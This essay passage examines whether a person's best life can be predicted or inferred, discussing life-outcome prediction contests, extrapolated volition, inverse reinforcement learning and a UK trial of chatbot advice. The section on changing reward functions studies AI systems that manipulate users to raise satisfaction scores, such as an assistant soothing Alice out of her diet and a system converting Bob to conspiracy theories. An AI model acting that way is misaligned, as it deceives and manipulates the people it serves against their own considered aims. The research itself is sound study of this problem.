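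The difficulty would remain even if chance weren't real. "If she had auditioned" doesn't specify the day, the hour or what she had for breakfast, and small differences like these could lead to very different careers.

The usual reply is that she can compare expected values instead of single outcomes. If an audition would have had a 70 per cent chance of leading to a life worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of leading to one worth 0, its expected value was 7. Law, where she could count on 6, was therefore the worse option. This can be true even if there is no fact about how the audition would have gone. The calculation doesn't help if law and music are incomparable, and even if they are comparable, a cautious person might reasonably prefer the certain 6.

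The reply also switches from ranking lives to ranking options, and an option such as auditioning could lead to many different lives. Her best life is the one in which she auditions and wins. She could have led that life, but she couldn't have chosen it, because she couldn't choose to win. If we rank options, auditioning is best even if she fails and ends up with the worst life of all.

For someone still deciding, the expected value is probably enough, since people can choose only an option and its risks. It is less satisfying for someone looking back. Andreas, the dying guitar maker, wants to know whether he would have been happier at the firm, but he may only be able to learn whether the firm had the higher expected value.

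## The Fragile Families Challenge: how well a life can be predicted

Working out the expected value of an audition or a job at a guitar firm requires forecasting how each would probably turn out. A machine with detailed records of thousands of other lives might forecast this better than the person choosing. In 2017 the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and a large group of collaborators ran a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how accurate such forecasts could be.

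### The contest

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and visited homes to test vocabulary, measure height and weight, and observe the neighbourhood. By the time the children were 9, the researchers had collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

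The study team had collected the answers from age 15 but had not yet released them, so nobody else could look them up. Entrants predicted six outcomes: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household faced eviction, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. They saw these outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. This is easier than real forecasting, where nobody's outcome is known yet. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

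The organisers reported accuracy as R², which compares a team's errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the team's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no more accurate than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Suppose three children have GPAs of 2, 3 and 4. Guessing the average, 3, for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. A team that predicts 2.9, 3 and 3.1 has squared errors of 0.81, 0 and 0.81, which add up to 1.62, so its R² is 1 − 1.62/2, or 0.19.

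That was also the best score any team achieved for GPA. The best score for material hardship was about 0.2, and for each of the other four outcomes it was about 0.05. A benchmark model with only four variables scored nearly as well as the best entries and better than many of the teams. Its variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, from age 9.

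The teams used varied methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes. They all tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those with unusually high or low grades and those who faced an eviction or a layoff. This is a problem for identifying a person's best life, which may well be unusual.

An R² of 0.2 would help a little with a choice between two lives. Suppose people's life satisfaction typically varies by 2 points around the average, and an adviser can predict it with an R² of 0.2. The adviser's typical error is then about 1.8 points. If the forecast is 7 for law and 6 for music, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, law will turn out better about 65 per cent of the time. The odds improve if the two errors share a cause, such as a cheerful temperament the adviser overlooked, because the shared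 error cancels out.

### Why the forecasts missed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. The researchers deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best algorithm's prediction. The main interviewer did not know the children's predicted or actual grades.

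Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into *irreducible error* and *learning error*. In a group of children with identical answers to every question in the data, half might have a GPA of 2 and half a GPA of 4. The best possible prediction for each child is 3, which has an average squared error of 1. This error is irreducible because no algorithm can tell these children apart. If an algorithm predicts 3.2 instead, its average squared error rises to 1.04. The extra 0.04 is learning error, which comes from not knowing the group's true average.

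Irreducible error had several sources, including important events that happened after the last measurements at age 9. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and dropped out. A boy called Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term when his GPA was measured, he worked in the basement and played video games, and his GPA was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15.

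The study could have recorded other facts by age 9, but it missed them or recorded them too crudely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola's GPA was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. That answer couldn't show that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out. Her predicted GPA was 2.71 and her actual GPA was 1.25.

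These explanations are plausible, but interviews with 40 families can't show how much each source contributed to the total error. Other children may have lost a father without their grades falling. The interviews also didn't reveal a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The neighbour mattered to Lola, but asking every family about neighbours might have improved the predictions for very few other children.

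Asking more questions can also increase learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, the number of possible combinations would have nearly 3,900 digits, and the algorithms had the grades of only 2,121 children to learn from. An expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and let only pairs of them interact, but that would still leave 500,500 quantities to estimate. Data from more families would reduce learning error, but it wouldn't help to distinguish children whose records are identical.

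Lundberg and colleagues don't treat chance as a separate source of error. The death of Bella's father comes closest to chance, but a doctor who examined him when she was nine might have seen a warning sign. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to any fixed division between reducible and irreducible error, because researchers are quickly eliminating some kinds of error. Lundberg and colleagues could accept much of this, since they call error irreducible only for a given set of measurements. But better measurements can't record events that haven't happened yet, and for someone choosing a career at 20, those events include nearly everything that will decide how it goes.

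### A model of Danish lives

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, argued that lives can be predicted better with much more detailed data. They used Danish registers from 2008 to 2015, which record jobs, incomes, places of residence and hospital visits by date. They turned each event into a short sentence in an artificial language, so that a person's life became a text. They then trained life2vec, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), to fill in hidden words and detect events in the wrong order.

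Its main task was to predict who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016, among people aged roughly 35 to 55. The researchers compared it with simpler methods:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing that the person survives | 50.0% |
| Age and sex only | 55.5% |
| Logistic regression | 63.9% |
| Simple neural network | 76.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | 77.8% |
| life2vec | 78.8% |

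More than 95 per cent of these people survived, so always guessing survival would be over 95 per cent accurate by the usual measure. It scores only 50 per cent here because this measure gives deaths and survivals equal weight. The figure is therefore easy to misread. A model that is right about 70 per cent of the people who die and 88 per cent of those who survive would score 79 per cent. If 200 people in a group of 10,000 died, it would correctly flag 140 of them, but it would also flag 1,176 survivors. Only about 11 per cent of the people it flagged would die, though that is still more than five times the average risk and would interest an insurer.

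In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, the health researcher Christina Silcox says she wouldn't quit her job and go to the Bahamas because of an AI prediction about her death. Michael Ludkovski, who studies actuarial science, says actuaries give people a risk score that allows for uncertainty, rather than predicting whether they will live or die.

Savcisens and colleagues tested life2vec on a random sample of people left out of its training data, but these people lived through the same four years as those it had learned from. The test shows that the model can generalise to other Danes, but it doesn't show that the model can predict outcomes in a later period with new treatments or a new disease. Two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack were among the deaths that life2vec had rated least likely.

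We can't conclude from these scores that Danish lives are more predictable than American ones, because the two projects predicted different outcomes (death within four years and grades six years later) and measured accuracy differently. The older recurrent network did almost as well as life2vec with the same records, so the data seem to have mattered more than the new architecture. life2vec also predicted people's answers to four questions about how outgoing they were, but it clearly beat the older network on only two of them.

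### Language models and a contest about births

life2vec needed records of millions of people. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, got by with 65,606 Germans from a long-running household survey, by starting with a language model that had already learned from ordinary text how words like "apprenticeship" and "nurse" are related. They wrote out each person's life as a series of events and trained the model to continue it. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) similarly turned official records into text, in order to predict when people would move home.

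LifeSentence predicted the type of a person's next recorded event correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best conventional method. It predicted both the type and the person's age at the event correctly 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent. It improved on conventional methods much more in predicting when the next event would happen than what it would be.

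Some of these events were also easy to predict. The end of military service almost always follows its beginning, and the researchers had entered a retirement at 67 for anyone with no record of retiring earlier. When they inserted a random event from elsewhere into someone's history and tested whether the model could find it, marriages and divorces were the hardest to spot. A person choosing between lives probably cares more about a divorce than about when their pension starts.

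LifeSentence can also simulate the rest of a person's life. These simulations covered 23 years on average, and turning one into the person's actual history took about eight changes, compared with 20 or more for simulations by other neural networks. But LifeSentence generates a single future without estimating how likely it is. Liu and colleagues say the model must be able to express uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals. An adviser calculating expected values would also need those probabilities.

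A newer contest suggests that life outcomes are still hard to predict, even with language models. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used survey answers and others used registers covering the whole population. Their methods ranged from logistic regression to transformers and a large language model, and the advanced methods did no better than the classical ones.

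The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. For example, a model scores 0.59 if it predicts 59 of every 100 actual births and 59 of every 100 births it predicts happen. The best score was 0.59 with the registers and 0.76 with the survey. The registers cover far more people, but a survey can record what people feel and intend.

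The organisers also estimated how much chance limits these predictions. They simulated the biology of conception and pregnancy, in which couples who behave identically may have different results. A forecaster who knew everything except the outcome of this biological chance would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task and 0.88 to 0.96 on the register task. The actual scores were lower, so better data and methods might help. But the simulation covered only chance in reproduction. Meeting a partner may also depend on chance, which would lower the highest possible score further.

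### Forecasting a life without changing it

Suppose a future model could predict perfectly what everyone will do and how satisfied they will be. It might predict that the clarinettist will join the law firm and have a satisfaction level of 6. Every such prediction could come true, and she still wouldn't know how satisfied she would have been in an orchestra. As with Levitt's job-leavers, the musicians in the data may differ from her in ways that affect how their lives go.

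Editing the input to a predictive model doesn't solve this. In one Danish record, a period of sick leave raised life2vec's estimate of a woman's risk of dying. If she had worked while ill, the estimate would have been lower, but her illness would have been just as dangerous. Savcisens and colleagues therefore present such patterns as a starting point for research into causes.

Liu and colleagues describe LifeSentence as a tool for exploring "what-if" questions. A user could, for example, add a child to a woman's history and ask the model to continue it. The model has learned that women's incomes tend to fall after a birth while men's keep rising, but the continuation would show only what usually follows a birth in histories like hers. The researchers also can't tell how much such patterns come from German lives and how much from stereotypes in the text the language model was first trained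 on. A convincing simulated life may therefore be a poor guide to how having a child would affect her.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

When Charles's mother saw his poor grades, she banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. If an algorithm had warned her at the start of the term, she might have acted sooner and made the warning false. The prediction would then have scored badly in the contest, even though it was very useful to Charles. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to care less about accuracy and more about whether predictions improve outcomes.

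A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose the clarinettist will practise for an audition only if a machine gives her at least a 50 per cent chance of winning the place. With practice her chance is 70 per cent, and without it 10 per cent. A forecast of 70 per cent leads her to practise and a forecast of 10 per cent leads her not to, so either forecast would be correct. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but she has a strong reason to want the first.

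If confidence makes her lazy, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose that any forecast of 50 per cent or more leads her to practise less and leaves her with a 30 per cent chance, while any lower forecast frightens her into practising and gives her a 70 per cent chance. Any forecast she hears will then be wrong. This depends on her behaviour changing suddenly at 50 per cent. If her chance instead fell steadily from 90 per cent when she heard "0" to 40 per cent when she heard "100", a forecast of 60 per cent would be exactly right.

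In the first case, the machine could avoid much of this by giving her two forecasts, 70 per cent if she practises and 10 per cent if she doesn't. Both can remain true after she hears them, and together they give her what she needs to decide. But they require an estimate of how practising would change her chances, which the machine can't get just by predicting whether she will practise.

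## Extrapolated volition: a machine that infers what a person would want

The clarinettist can use a forecast for each option to see where practising will probably lead, but she still has to know what she wants. Perhaps a machine could work that out too. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superhumanly capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

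In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, because he asked for it only on a wrong guess. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Fred with the right information resembles Railton's Lonnie-Plus, and Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online article on the theory behind the proposal, lists Railton's account among its closest antecedents. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to calculate the kind of advice that Railton's imagined adviser would give.

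His proposal was for humanity as a whole, and "coherent" refers to whatever people's extrapolated wishes agree on. But the method starts with individuals, so we can describe it for one person.

### From a mind to a recommendation

1. **Model the person.** The machine starts from a complete readout of her brain or a rougher model of her mind.
2. **Extrapolate.** It works out how that mind would change under better conditions. A later account by Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, perhaps with more self-control.
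3. **Measure the results.** It checks how predictable and consistent her extrapolated wishes are, and how far they are from her present ones.
4. **Act only where they agree.** It leaves everything else alone.

Extrapolation can involve more than correcting factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The machine finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing isn't part of Fred's volition. This seems right, but it favors Fred's conscience over his hatred, and Yudkowsky admits that extrapolating a person with more self-control raises the question of which parts of that person should control the others.

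The third step uses three measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. The woman who would prefer childlessness if she were a parent and parenthood if she were childless is muddled in this sense. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. The person would accept a short-distance wish as soon as someone explained it, and a medium-distance wish only after long education and argument. A long-distance wish would make no sense to them.

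In the original proposal, the machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. When spread and muddle are too great, the machine leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts down. Later in the same essay, he made his rules about how much agreement the machine needs optional, because they might make early mistakes too hard to undo.

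Suppose the machine extrapolates the clarinettist's wishes a thousand times, varying whatever it can't predict. The failed music career comes last in 990 runs, the orchestra comes first in 520 and law comes first in 480. The machine could warn her away from the failed career, but it hasn't found a single best life, so it should leave the choice between law and the orchestra to her.

Even this would be a lot to trust to a machine. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because we predict each other badly and enjoy interfering too much. He would rather a machine set a few background rules for everyone than arrange the details of each person's life. He also rejected starting with a separate extrapolation for each individual, because the designers would have to permanently decide who counts as an individual and how individuals' wishes interact.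 He later added that the scheme is too difficult for a first attempt at such an AI.

### The order of the arguments

A person's final view may depend on which argument she hears first, or on her mood when she hears it. In the earlier example, life A has more achievement, life B has more companionship, and A is better only if achievement gets more than 5/9 of the weight. Suppose a woman starts by giving achievement a weight of 0.5. She takes an argument about wasted talent seriously only if that weight is at least 0.5, in which case the argument raises it to 0.7. She takes an argument about loneliness seriously only if the weight is at most 0.5, in which case the argument lowers it to 0.3.

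If she hears about talent first, her weight rises to 0.7, the argument about loneliness no longer moves her, and she ranks A first. If she hears about loneliness first, her weight falls to 0.3 and she ranks B first. She considers the same arguments and facts in both cases.

Yudkowsky replies that the machine should not act where extrapolation gives incoherent answers. People may coherently want not to be killed but have no coherent wishes about pizza toppings, so the machine should protect their lives and not interfere with their choice of toppings. He thinks that if the machine finds no coherence anywhere, its designers have probably chosen a bad way to extrapolate. In our example, the two orders rank A and B in opposite ways, so the machine does nothing about that choice. Both orders put C last, so it can advise her against C.

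This is a good answer to the worry that the machine would impose an arbitrary life on someone, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know which life is best. The machine also can't always tell her why it has no answer. Yudkowsky counts a result as spread whether it depends on quantum chance, on facts the machine lacks or on calculations it can't finish. If the machine only lacks facts, she may have a best life that it hasn't found.

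Low spread can mislead too. If the designers always present the argument about talent first, every run ends at 0.7 and the runs agree perfectly. Even if the designers tried every order, they would still have to decide which arguments to include. Arbital distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change our minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that in effect hacks the brain. If every run included that pattern, the runs would also agree. The article proposes telling the two apart by conditions that the person herself would endorse, but what she endorses may also depend on the order in which she considers the arguments.

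Even a trivial circle of preferences can be resolved in several ways. Yudkowsky considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could ask her to choose from all three at once, measure which she would enjoy most, explain the circle to her and ask again, or just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Any of these will do for a pizza. But Robin's values produce the same kind of circle among the scholar, the shop worker and the surfer, and choosing her life by how much she would enjoy it means siding with the hedonist.

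### Learning values from behaviour

All this assumes that the machine has a model of what the person values now. Since nobody can read values from a brain scan, researchers have tried to infer them from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers give a machine a reward function, a rule that scores actions and their results, and the machine learns to act in ways that score highly. In *inverse* reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone act and infers the reward function she seems to be following.

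To infer what a person would want, a machine needs an assumption about how people turn their goals into actions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, someone who values law at 6 and music at 5 would choose law about 73 per cent of the time. A machine that observes this rate can infer that she values law one point more than music.

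This works if her mistakes are random. But if she means to practise the clarinet every evening and always puts it off to watch television, the machine will infer that she prefers television. Researchers have built models that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sightedness. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that, in general, no amount of observation can separate a person's goals from their biases.

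They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and irrationality. We see only the behaviour. Three very different combinations always fit it:

| Her planner | Her reward function | What would serve her goals |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does now |
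| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Anything but what she does now |
| Behaves the same way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

Every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces what she actually does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't help. Asking her wouldn't solve the problem either, since her answers are also behaviour. Someone who always aimed at the opposite of her goals might sincerely tell us she loved her job.

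An earlier result implies that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The person's behaviour does not rule out that reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. The combinations in the table are very simple if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, even though they look contrived.

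Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the clarinettist would do is a million bits long. Any full account of her goals and planning must also reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. The accounts in the table add perhaps 100 bits of instructions to that program. A friend's account would mention her love of music, her fear of auditions and her habit of putting things off. It might add 5,000 bits, because it has to separate her mistakes from her aims, which her behaviour alone doesn't do. A machine designed to favour short programs will therefore choose the accounts in the table over the friend's. The friend's account is also about as short as its exact opposite, in which she hates music and plans perversely, because reversing both parts takes hardly any extra code.

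This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof that every reward function fits, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the friend's account was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their conclusion holds for "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

They argue that the machine needs *normative assumptions*, which it can't get from observation. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A machine could assume, for instance, that people rarely aim at the opposite of what they want, that they choose better when rested and well informed, or that regret is usually a sign of a mistake. A language model trained on human writing has probably picked up many such assumptions, along with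 people's disagreements about them.

The assumption that people aren't perverse is hard to dispute, and it removes the second row of the table. The assumption about regret is less reliable. It would help with the clarinettist who never practises, but not with a parent who has no regrets because having a child changed her values. No assumption of this kind settles whether Rawls's grass counter is making a mistake or pursuing his goal. The machine could decide that only if it had a standard for what is worth wanting.

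### A commitment looks like a preference

A machine that could recognise people's mistakes might still misread a choice between two careers that are on a par. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that standard models of choice cannot represent parity. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, such a model implies that she finds the pie better or equally good, but she may think it is neither better than the sorbet nor equally good.

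In Villiger's example, tennis and soccer are on a par for someone who commits to tennis. She will choose tennis again, just as if she had always preferred it. If she had drifted into tennis instead, she might play soccer next time, just as if she were indifferent. Villiger therefore thinks parity is almost impossible to infer from behaviour.

Drifting may be easier to detect than he suggests. Suppose we offer soccer on a slightly better pitch. An indifferent person should now choose soccer, but a drifter may still choose either game, even though she always picks the better pitch when both options are soccer. Random error can't easily explain why she chooses consistently between pitches but not between sports. But nobody chooses a career often enough for this test to work. The test also can't distinguish commitment to tennis from a strong preference for it, because either would lead someone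 to turn down the better soccer pitch.

If the machine misclassifies a commitment as a preference, it may wrongly report that law is better for a very similar person. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag possible cases of parity when the options involve different kinds of value, neither value dominates the other, and several explanations fit the data equally well. The last sign is weak because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, many explanations fit any behaviour. The system also needs a standard for judging whether one value dominates another.

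Goodman disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about why inference fails. They treat a person's reward function as real but hidden, and think the right assumptions could help us find it. Goodman thinks a person may have no settled preference until she chooses. If so, adding assumptions would produce a definite answer where none existed. Extrapolation might do better than observation here. If half of the clarinettist's simulated selves committed to law and half to music, the machine would find a wide spread and leave the choice to her. But it might find the same spread if one career were better and the simulated selves failed to recognize this for different reasons.

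### Changing the person to suit the machine

A machine scored on how satisfied a person is can raise its score by improving her life or by making her easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that calming people's worries about their health satisfies them more than nagging them does. So it reassures her, and Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

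A second example shows why maximising satisfaction over time can reward this. An AI system can either do nothing, which scores 0, or show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer after one round. Bob rates each round at −100 before he becomes a believer and at +100 afterwards. Showing him the theories for *n* rounds therefore scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is 100 for three rounds and 800 for ten. By Bob's original values, ten rounds score −1,000.

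The machine could instead use the values the person starts with. Arbital's account of morality is similar. What is right for someone to do depends on her mind as it is now, so taking a pill that made her want to kill people wouldn't make killing right. Using initial values protects Bob if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the machine will keep showing him conspiracy theories, an outcome Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". Extrapolating his initial values would help, since he might drop the theories if he knew the facts. But extrapolation wouldn't settle whether a childless woman should give her present values priority over those she would have as a parent.

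The scores don't determine which version of Bob to trust. Suppose he is a child who hates music lessons but would love them after the first one. The scores could be the same, yet many people would now think the influence was good for him. Carroll and colleagues say of their own example that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

They compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and find that each either rewards influencing people in ways they might reject or is so cautious that the machine often does nothing. One cautious rule allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. It works like Robin's unanimity ranking and has the same weakness. If Alice could come to hate vegetables, the rule might forbid helping her eat them.

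Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive account of what is optimal when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one. An assistant could also help Alice acceptably without identifying her best life.

### Rules for influencing preferences

One answer is to stop judging a system by how well it satisfies preferences. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) worries about systems that satisfy wants they helped to create, and proposes judging them by what they add to people's lasting ability to flourish. A system would then get no credit for Bob's new enthusiasm in itself. But this standard is close to an objective list, because it counts health, relationships and meaning among its goods, and a hedonist would reject it.

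In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose five rules to limit how a system may change people's preferences while trying to improve their well-being. The rules cover factual error, later approval, the amount of influence, inner conflict and open options. Kanwal and Tran don't want to ban influence, because any system that people use for long will affect what they want.

The rule about facts is the least controversial. A system must not act in ways that are expected to increase the factual errors that shape a person's preferences. This protects Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, and it doesn't depend on any theory of well-being. But a system can also influence someone with carefully chosen truths. It could show the clarinettist the standing ovation in Vienna and never mention the child's birthday party.

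The rule about later approval requires that the person not later wish things had gone differently. Bob the believer would approve of his conversion, so this rule alone doesn't protect him. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. They don't specify the size of the limit, which can determine which life a person ends up preferring. If a woman would otherwise have given achievement a weight of 0.5, a system that may move that weight by 0.05 can raise it to 0.55, where she still prefers life B, but a system that may move it by 0.1 can raise it to 0.6, where she prefers life A.

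Their formula for this limit also has a loophole, because it compares average preferences. If a system were equally likely to move her to 0.1 or to 0.9, the average would stay at 0.5 and the formula would show no influence. Comparing the whole range of results would close the loophole, but would still require knowing what she would have wanted without the system. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the comparison in some settings and a human tutor in others. They concede that non-intervention is the wrong comparison for someone whose preferences already result from addiction or discrimination. Recognising such cases requires knowing which preferences are bad for a person.

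The rule against inner conflict has a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who earns money to support her family but works so much that she neglects them. They would restore harmony by changing her goals at work. A system could also restore it by making her care less about her family, and ruling that out requires a judgement about which commitment matters more. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle what a system should do until someone decides which changes in preferences count as improvements. The well-being the system is supposed to improve includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, and they don't say how to weigh the two.

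Their last rule is that a system unsure what a person wants should protect her ability to shape her own future instead of steering her towards one goal. This is sensible when the system can't tell whether the clarinettist prefers law or music. The system could help her keep up her practice while she studies for her law exams. But she can't pursue both careers fully for long, and she might lose the orchestra if the system kept postponing the choice.

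## A British trial of AI advice: what a machine adviser can settle

No machine can yet extrapolate a person's wishes, but many people already ask chatbots what to do with their lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they ran a randomised trial to find out whether people act on such advice and whether it does them any good.

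### The trial

The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. In eight versions, the chatbot discussed a problem related to the person's chosen topic. These versions covered every combination of three settings, each on or off: instructions stressing safety, instructions to give specific advice, and access to the person's background and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, the chatbot discussed hobbies or interests. About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later.

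By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal data raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The other two settings made no clear difference. People with the most serious problems followed the advice least often, but 62 per cent of them did. People were about as likely to follow advice that was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse as other advice.

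Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being with a combined score from questionnaires on subjects such as mood, depression, anxiety, sleep and social life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference had essentially disappeared (−0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04). People whose chatbot had their personal data scored slightly higher than those whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than the control group.

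People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true when the advice was about hobbies. Nobody was randomly assigned to follow advice, so people who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

### What the trial leaves open

Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either conversation compares with having none. Both groups were back near their starting level after two to three weeks, but we don't know where they would have been without a conversation. The participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

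The follow-up was also very early for decisions about a career or a marriage. Levitt's coin-tossers showed no clear gain from important changes after two months but a large one after six. Most of the problems in the British trial were fairly minor. Rare successes may also barely change an average. If the advice led one person in fifty to a decision that raised her score by a full point, the average would rise by only 0.02, well within the range the researchers found.

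The researchers did look for harm to individuals. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar with and without personal advice. But similar rates, like Levitt's averages, could hide harm to some people and help for others. The researchers also ran every reply through a filter that replaced potentially harmful advice. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply.

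The result also depends partly on the standard of well-being. If the chatbot persuaded someone to start caring for a difficult parent, an objective-list theorist might think her life had improved even if her mood and sleep had suffered. The trial also covers only one conversation with one model, which was already more than a year old. A newer adviser that remembers months of conversations might be more useful, more persuasive or both.

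### Easy and hard choices

An adviser's usefulness can depend on the kind of decision. Villiger sorts decisions into easy, hard and transformative choices. He assumes that an AI system draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, and that its users can roughly judge its accuracy. The trial gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, because people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as other advice.

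In an easy choice, the person could in principle rank the options herself, though the choice may still matter a great deal. Suppose the clarinettist has decided on music and wants the conservatoire that gives her the best chance of an orchestral job. An AI system could find schools she hadn't heard of, compare their graduates' careers and help her work out how much she minds moving abroad.

She doesn't have to examine every school. Villiger holds that it is rational to stop searching once the likely benefit of looking further is smaller than the effort it would take. This is good advice for making a decision, but someone who follows it may stop before she finds the best option. A longer list can leave her worse off if the system adds mostly poor schools in no particular order and she settles for one of them.

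In a hard choice, the options are on a par, as law and music may be, and more information won't put either ahead. Villiger thinks AI can still help a person commit herself to one. In his example, someone torn between medicine and philosophy talks to a chatbot and realises that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others, or finds a reason in its text that she hadn't considered and makes it her own. If she merely does what the chatbot recommends, she hasn't committed herself, because the choice doesn't rest on any reason of hers.

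This distinction may be hard to apply. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and an exploratory analysis also linked flattery to following advice. Someone who chose medicine because a chatbot had praised her compassion might sincerely believe that the reason was her own. One possible check is whether she still finds the reason convincing a month later, after talking to people who don't flatter her.

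### Can a machine supply the missing values?

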